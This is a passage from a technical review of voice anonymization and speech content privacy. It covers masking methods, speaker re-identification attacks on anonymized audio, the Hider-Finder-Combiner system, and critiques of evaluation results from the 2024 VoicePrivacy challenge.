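The MER also requires a true transcript, which a device that masks speech as it records would not have. Chhaglani, Kandepuneni and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, estimate leakage without one by running several recognizers on the altered audio. If the recognizers agree, the words are probably still recoverable. Across 100 utterances and 13 privacy settings, disagreement among six recognizers correlated at 0.80 with the errors of a seventh used as the attacker. The method was less reliable for individual words, and on average only about 61% of the words it flagged as exposed were correct. Chhaglani and colleagues tested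 it on systems that suppress speech in general, but the same check could show whether a masked name is still audible.

Neither of Williams's two experiments includes an attacker who tries to undo a reversal, train a recognizer on masked speech, or guess a hidden word from its context. The recognizers in both experiments transcribe whole sentences. The 2024 paper leaves to future work which masks are hardest to break and what an attacker would need to know. The experiments also keep the original speaker code, so they do not show how well masking would work with a change of voice.

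### An agenda for content privacy

The position paper, written in 2022 and posted online in 2023, describes three challenges. The first is to find masking algorithms for different kinds of content and attack, which Williams and colleagues think requires a taxonomy of private information. They also ask how much of a word needs hiding. For someone born in the twentieth century, for example, masking the decade and exact year of birth may be enough. The second is to predict how masking affects later uses of the recording, and they propose shared tasks with common baseline tools. The third is to agree, through an international working group, on objective measures that could support legal compliance.

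They also argue that individuals should choose their own level of privacy. A speech recognizer could be trained never to transcribe credit card numbers, but a person shopping by voice needs it to transcribe them. The 2021 paper similarly suggests settings that change between home and public places. Individual choice is harder to apply when a microphone picks up bystanders. The position paper raises this case but doesn't say whose choice should prevail.

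### Identifying speakers from the remaining words

Masking a name removes only the most obvious clue to the speaker's identity in what they say. Since 2025, several groups have measured how well attackers can identify speakers from the remaining words.

Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Say*, trained the language model BERT to verify speakers from transcripts alone. On the challenge's audiobook recordings, its mean EER was about 35%. The EER was below 20% for 10 of the 58 enrolled readers, and 1.6% for one whose text was full of words such as "church", "Vatican" and "heretics". Aloradi, Gaznepoglu and colleagues (2025), in *VoxATtack*, gave an attacker both the anonymized audio and the true transcripts. Adding the transcripts lowered the EER by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points across seven anonymization systems.

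Much of this leak comes from the audiobooks, since each reader's utterances tend to share a subject. In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, transcribed and resynthesized speech had an EER of 34.8% for the audiobooks and 45.9% for spontaneous conversations. The EER for conversations was 43.3% when the attacker also trained on conversations.

However, removing the shared subject matter does not make anonymized voices safe. In *VoxAnon*, Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026) built a test set in which each speaker's enrollment and trial recordings come from videos with dissimilar content. Semi-informed attackers still had EERs of 18% to 31% against three baseline systems from the challenge.

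Words matter more when an attacker has many utterances from one person. Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues tested this on anonymized telephone calls with a lazy-informed attacker in *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026).

| EER (%) by number of utterances | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, averaged over utterances | 43.8 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
| Words | 39.6 | 32.5 | 28.2 |
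| Sound and words, with sound pooled in detail | 37.2 | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| Sound alone, pooled in detail | 37.1 | 28.5 | 22.8 |

The words alone identified speakers better than a simple average of the sound. But combining words and sound worked hardly better than a sound-only attack that pooled the short frames of all the utterances before summarizing them, although the sound-only attack had more speakers to train on. A semi-informed version of the sound-only attack reached 7.0% with 15 utterances. So for this anonymization system, the disguised voice still revealed more about a speaker's identity than the words did.

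Aggazzotti and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defense against attacks that identify speakers by their words. They paired calls from the same speaker on different topics and calls from different speakers on the same topic, so that the attack couldn't rely on topic. Language models then replaced personal details with fictional ones and rewrote the transcripts, which reduced the attack's performance to around chance. Rewriting several utterances together protected speakers better than rewriting them one at a time. The attacker had no paraphrased speech to learn from, and an attacker with access to some might do better. Paraphrasing also removes the speaker's own wording, which a court or a researcher studying speech may need.

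## Trading privacy against usefulness, and measuring both

Removing more of a speaker's identity usually damages the rest of the speech more, and users differ in how much damage they would accept. *Voice Conversion-based Privacy through Adversarial Information Hiding* (Webber, Watts and colleagues, 2024) describes a system intended to make that balance adjustable. Jacob Webber of the University of Edinburgh led the work, and Williams was the fourth of five authors.

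### The Hider, the Finder and the Combiner

The system has three neural networks, in an arrangement that Webber first used in 2020 to change the pitch of speech. The Hider converts a spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency over time, into a hidden sequence of the same length. The Finder receives only this sequence and estimates the probability that it came from each of the 904 speakers in the training data. The Combiner rebuilds the spectrogram from the sequence and a numerical profile of a voice. A separate program, the vocoder, then turns the spectrogram into sound.

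During training, the Combiner receives the original speaker's own profile, so it can rebuild the input even if the Hider has removed the voice. To anonymize a recording, the user supplies someone else's profile. Anonymization does not use the Finder, so the system also works for new speakers.

Webber and colleagues drew a random VCTK speaker for each utterance. They rejected the approach of the challenge baseline B1, which chooses among the voices least like the original, because an attacker who knew the rule could infer that the real speaker probably had the opposite characteristics.

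Training alternates between the Finder, which minimizes L_finder, and the other two networks, which minimize L_G:

L_finder = (1/C) Σ_c (F(c | H(x)) − I(c | x))²

L_leakage = (1/C) Σ_c (F(c | H(x)) − p(c))²

L_G = L_combiner + β L_leakage

C is the number of speakers, x is the spectrogram, H(x) is the hidden sequence, and F(c | H(x)) is the probability the Finder assigns to speaker c. I(c | x) is 1 for the true speaker and 0 for everyone else. p(c) is the prior probability of speaker c, before anyone has heard the recording. L_combiner measures the error in the rebuilt spectrogram, and β sets the weight of hiding relative to accurate rebuilding.

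Suppose there are four equally common speakers, and the Finder gives a probability of 0.70 to the right one and 0.10 to each of the others. L_finder is then 0.03 and L_leakage is 0.0675. If the Hider removes every clue, the Finder's best guess is 0.25 for each speaker, so L_leakage falls to zero and L_finder rises to 0.1875.

Williams's codebook model used gradient reversal, which rewards an encoder for any increase in the classifier's error, even when the classifier is confidently wrong. But if one speaker's speech always looked like another's, an attacker could learn the substitution. The leakage loss is instead lowest when the Finder has learned nothing beyond the prior.

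Webber and colleagues call their aim "differential privacy", by which they mean the ability to choose how much information to hide. In computer science the term normally refers to a mathematical guarantee. A randomized procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ that the guarantee covers and any set S of outputs:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely for one input as for the other. That limit holds against every attacker, including those using future software. The weight β provides no such limit, so only tests against particular attackers can show how well the system protects a speaker.

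### Whether β controls the balance

Webber and colleagues tested four values of β using the data and scoring software from the 2024 challenge. In informal trials, values below 0.05 had little effect on the speaker's identity, and training with values above 0.07 no longer produced acceptable audio. In this table, the attacker has also anonymized the enrollment recordings.

| β | WER (%) | UAR (%) | EER, men (%) | EER, women (%) | Combiner loss | Leakage loss |
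|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 1.8 | 71.1 | 0.4 | 8.8 | – | – |
| 0.050 | 31.0 | 46.8 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 0.0296 | 0.0057 |
| 0.060 | 3.6 | 49.4 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 0.0250 | 0.0042 |
| 0.065 | 6.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 14.6 | 0.0268 | 0.0015 |
| 0.070 | 3.3 | 48.4 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 0.0248 | 0.0014 |

Between the lowest and highest β settings, the EER fell by more than half for men and the words became much clearer. A larger β should instead hide more of the voice and raise the EER, probably making the words harder to understand. The change was uneven, with both EER and WER rising again at 0.065. At 0.070, the EER for women was only 1.5 points higher than for untouched speech.

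The four models show a trade-off between privacy and intelligibility. From lowest to highest EER, their β settings are 0.070, 0.060, 0.065 and 0.050. Ranking them by WER or Combiner loss gives the same order, but ranking them by leakage loss does not, and the model with the highest EER also had the highest leakage. This suggests that the verifier did worse on some models because their speech was more distorted, rather than because the Hider had removed more of the speaker's identity. Webber and colleagues report only one model per setting, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed. The results do not show that a user could get more privacy by raising β.

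The leakage figures are hard to interpret. If the Finder's outputs are true probabilities for 904 speakers, the formula cannot give more than 2/904, or about 0.0022, but two of the four reported losses are well above that. The team may have scaled the loss differently or left the outputs unnormalized.

Even an accurate leakage figure would cover only what this Finder could detect. The Finder learned to distinguish 904 audiobook readers, and Webber and colleagues expect the system to hide mainly what separates those readers, possibly leaving accent and intonation intact. The hidden sequence is also as long as the input, so it preserves the speaker's timing. They suggest using a fixed-size representation to conceal that timing.

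Much of the loss of emotion came from the vocoder. Passing ordinary speech through it without anonymization lowered the UAR from 71.1% to 56.7%, and the best of the four models lost only another 7 points. Resynthesis also caused much of the damage in Williams's masking experiments. Webber and colleagues did not run a listening test, which they considered unnecessary for intelligibility because the WERs were low. Their claim that the system changes how listeners perceive the speaker's identity therefore rests on software scores and published samples.

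### How the verifier's training changes the result

Webber and colleagues did not retrain the verifier on anonymized speech, so their attacker was lazy-informed. They measured EERs of 27.0% for men and 32.1% for women on baseline B2, the McAdams method, whereas Tomashenko and colleagues report 1.6% and 7.5% with a retrained verifier in the 2024 evaluation plan. The EERs of the Hider-Finder-Combiner system might also fall if the verifier were retrained.

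This undermines the claim that the system outperforms baseline B1 in both privacy and usefulness. Webber and colleagues could not rerun B1, so they quoted a WER of 6.3% and EERs of 6.7% for men and 10.6% for women. On those figures, their models with β at 0.060 and 0.065 do better on every measure. But the challenge organizers tested their baselines only with retrained verifiers, so if the quoted EERs came from the organizers, B1 faced the stronger attacker. The final version of the evaluation plan also lists a WER of 2.9% for B1, better than any of the four models achieved.

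Tests with a retrained verifier can still overestimate privacy. In *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation*, Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025) examined a published system whose new voice depends entirely on the original one. Its EER was 41% against a retrained verifier, but fell to 10% when they retrained the verifier on speech with randomly chosen new voices.

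Two utterances by the same person get nearly the same new voice. If speaker A always becomes voice B in the training data, the verifier can learn to label voice B as A without finding any trace of A's own speech. This shortcut fails in the test because the speakers and their new voices differ from those in training. Random voices remove the shortcut, so the verifier has to learn from the traces of the original speech that remain after anonymization.

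Smaller mismatches can also inflate the EER. For baseline B5, the EER rose from 34.3% to 43.7% when the attacker's training data came from a version of the system with one different component. For B3, a similar change shifted the EER by only one percentage point.

Panariello and colleagues propose a check that does not require a better attack. They set aside a tenth of the anonymized training data and compare the verifier's EER on that portion with its EER on the test data. If the verifier does much better on the training speakers than properly matched verifiers do, its high test EER is suspect. The check detected every overestimate in their paper.

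A verifier may also miss some clues in a voice. In *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues converted more than a million recordings to randomly chosen voices while preserving their timing, then trained verifiers to identify the original speakers. Because the conversion removed most of the original timbre, the verifiers had to rely more on rhythm, accent, intonation and speaking style.

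Against baseline B4, a lazy-informed attacker had an EER of 44.5% using an ordinary verifier based on WavLM, a large pretrained speech network, and 32.0% using the version trained on converted voices. After both were retrained on B4's output, their EERs were nearly equal (14.5% and 14.8%), apparently because retraining teaches an ordinary verifier to use similar clues. The challenge's own verifier, a smaller network, had an EER of 30.3% on B4 even after retraining, so most of the improvement over it came from the stronger network. Bakari and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the original tone may have survived the conversion, so they cannot attribute the results entirely to rhythm, accent and style.

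### Speakers who are harder to protect

A stronger verifier gives a more reliable EER, but the EER is still one number for a whole group of speakers. Williams led a study of which people are easy or difficult to anonymize, *Anonymizing Speaker Voices* (Williams, Pizzi and colleagues, 2024). The study used similarity scores from speaker verification software and a large listening test in which people compared pairs of recordings. According to ScioWire's short summary, also titled *Anonymizing speaker voices*, the recordings came from systems in the 2020 challenge and the attacker was lazy-informed.

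They sorted speakers into sheep, goats, lambs and wolves, names that come from older research on speaker verification. The middle column gives each name's usual meaning in that research, and the last column gives what it would imply for an attack on anonymized speech.

| Group | Usual meaning | Implication for anonymized speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | The verifier recognizes them reliably | An attacker can still identify them |
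| Goats | The verifier often fails to recognize them | They are well protected |
| Lambs | Other people are easily mistaken for them | An attacker may attribute other people's recordings to them |
| Wolves | They are easily mistaken for other people | An attacker may attribute their recordings to someone else |

Williams and colleagues point out that the groups matter when researchers choose test speakers. The challenge's English test has only 29 enrolled speakers, so a few extra goats could make a system look safer than it would be for the public. A speaker's group may also depend on the attacker. A goat for a verifier trained on ordinary speech could become a sheep once the attacker retrains it.

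In their report on the 2024 challenge, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) cite the study when criticizing average EERs. They also found large differences between men and women. System T17 had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, while T33-2 had 24% for women and 37% for men. They also object that the EER does not correspond to the questions that matter under privacy law, such as whether someone can link a recording to a person or single that person out.

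Software and human listeners may also disagree about who is well hidden. A system meant to defeat verification software may need a different design from one meant to defeat a human eavesdropper, and when the two kinds of test disagree, it is unclear which result should be treated as correct. Williams took up this disagreement in a University of Southampton project on why some voices are harder to anonymize and how this affects people's trust in the technology. The university's *TAS Hub* page describes the project's aims but gives no results. Williams has also studied trust beyond anonymization in *Public perceptions of speech technology trust in the United Kingdom* (Williams, Azim and colleagues, 2026).

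### What the 2024 challenge achieved

The 2024 challenge shows how much other designs have advanced since Williams's codebook models. These are four of the 36 systems, all tested with retrained verifiers.

| System | Method | EER (%) | WER (%) | UAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | None | 4.6 | 1.85 | 71 |
| T8-1 | Transcribes the speech and synthesizes it in a new voice | 49.5 | 3.75 | 30.6 |
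| T8-5 | Chooses at random between T8-1 and a voice-conversion method | 41.3 | 3.2 | 47 |
| T10-2 | Encodes voice, words and pitch separately | 40.4 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| T9 | Blends features from several speakers and adds the original emotion | 34.5 | 2.4 | 61 |

No system was best on all three scores. T8-1 came close to perfect privacy and kept most of the words, but its UAR was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The emotion recognizer missed nearly all of the sad recordings, which the average partly obscures. Among the systems that followed the rules, T9 preserved words and emotion best at every privacy level up to 30%. It did better than all four Hider-Finder-Combiner models on all three scores, even though it was tested against a stronger attacker.

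Tomashenko and colleagues count six systems with an EER of at least 40%, but one of them, T12-5, has an EER of only 33.2% in the papers by Bakari and colleagues and by Chandra and colleagues. Systems with a component for preserving emotion generally kept more of it, so some of the apparent conflict between privacy and emotion arises because some systems weren't designed to preserve both.

T8-5 also provides a working control of the kind that Webber and colleagues had wanted. For each utterance, it chooses at random between T8-1 and a voice-conversion method that preserves emotion better but hides the speaker less well. Changing the odds shifted the balance between preserving emotion and protecting privacy, while the WER stayed between about 3.2% and 3.3%.

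T10-2 seemed to offer nearly the same privacy as T8-5 with much better emotion. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, compared them with a measure that treats the attack as identification. For each recording, they ranked 40 possible speakers by similarity and noted the position of the right one. If the right speaker appears at rank j with probability γ_j, the information disclosed, in bits, is:

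ε_j = log₂ N + log₂ γ_j

N is the number of possible speakers, here 40. With perfect anonymization, every rank has a probability of 1/40, and the disclosure is zero. For T10-2, the right speaker came first 69.4% of the time, which gives log₂ 40 + log₂ 0.694 ≈ 4.8 bits of the 5.3 needed to identify one person among 40. For T8-5, the right speaker came first 4.6% of the time, which gives about 0.9 bits.

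The next table sets these identification rates beside the EERs from two retrained verifiers.

| System | EER, challenge verifier (%) | EER, WavLM verifier (%) | Right speaker ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3 | 17.5 | 12.8 |
| B4 | 30.3 | 14.5 | 12.4 |
| B5 | 34.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| T8-5 | 40.9 | 22.8 | 4.6 |
| T10-2 | 40.8 | 32.2 | 69.4 |
| T12-5 | 33.2 | 23.9 | 5.4 |
| T25-1 | 39.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |

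The result for T10-2 probably comes from how its team prepared the data. The team did not anonymize the verifier's training speech utterance by utterance, as the rules required, and this can weaken the attack. Chandra and colleagues also suspect that the enrollment recordings kept the original voices, so the verifier would have been comparing original voices with anonymized ones. Their own test avoided that problem by mixing the enrollment and trial recordings. Bakari and colleagues also found that retraining one of their verifiers on T10-2's speech raised its EER from 22.1% to 29.2%, although retraining should have made the attack stronger.

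Similarity rank disclosure therefore revealed a faulty test when the EER did not, but its results depend on the attacker. With a verifier trained on ordinary speech, the correct speaker ranked first for B3 only 3.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% after retraining.

T8-5 did well on identification, but its EER fell from 40.9% to 22.8% with the WavLM verifier. It also chooses between methods at random, so some utterances get only the weaker protection of its voice-conversion method, which replaces each short stretch of speech with the most similar sounds from another speaker. Systems that used this method alone typically had an EER of no more than 10%. A speaker whose most sensitive sentence went through that method would be less safe than the system's average suggests.
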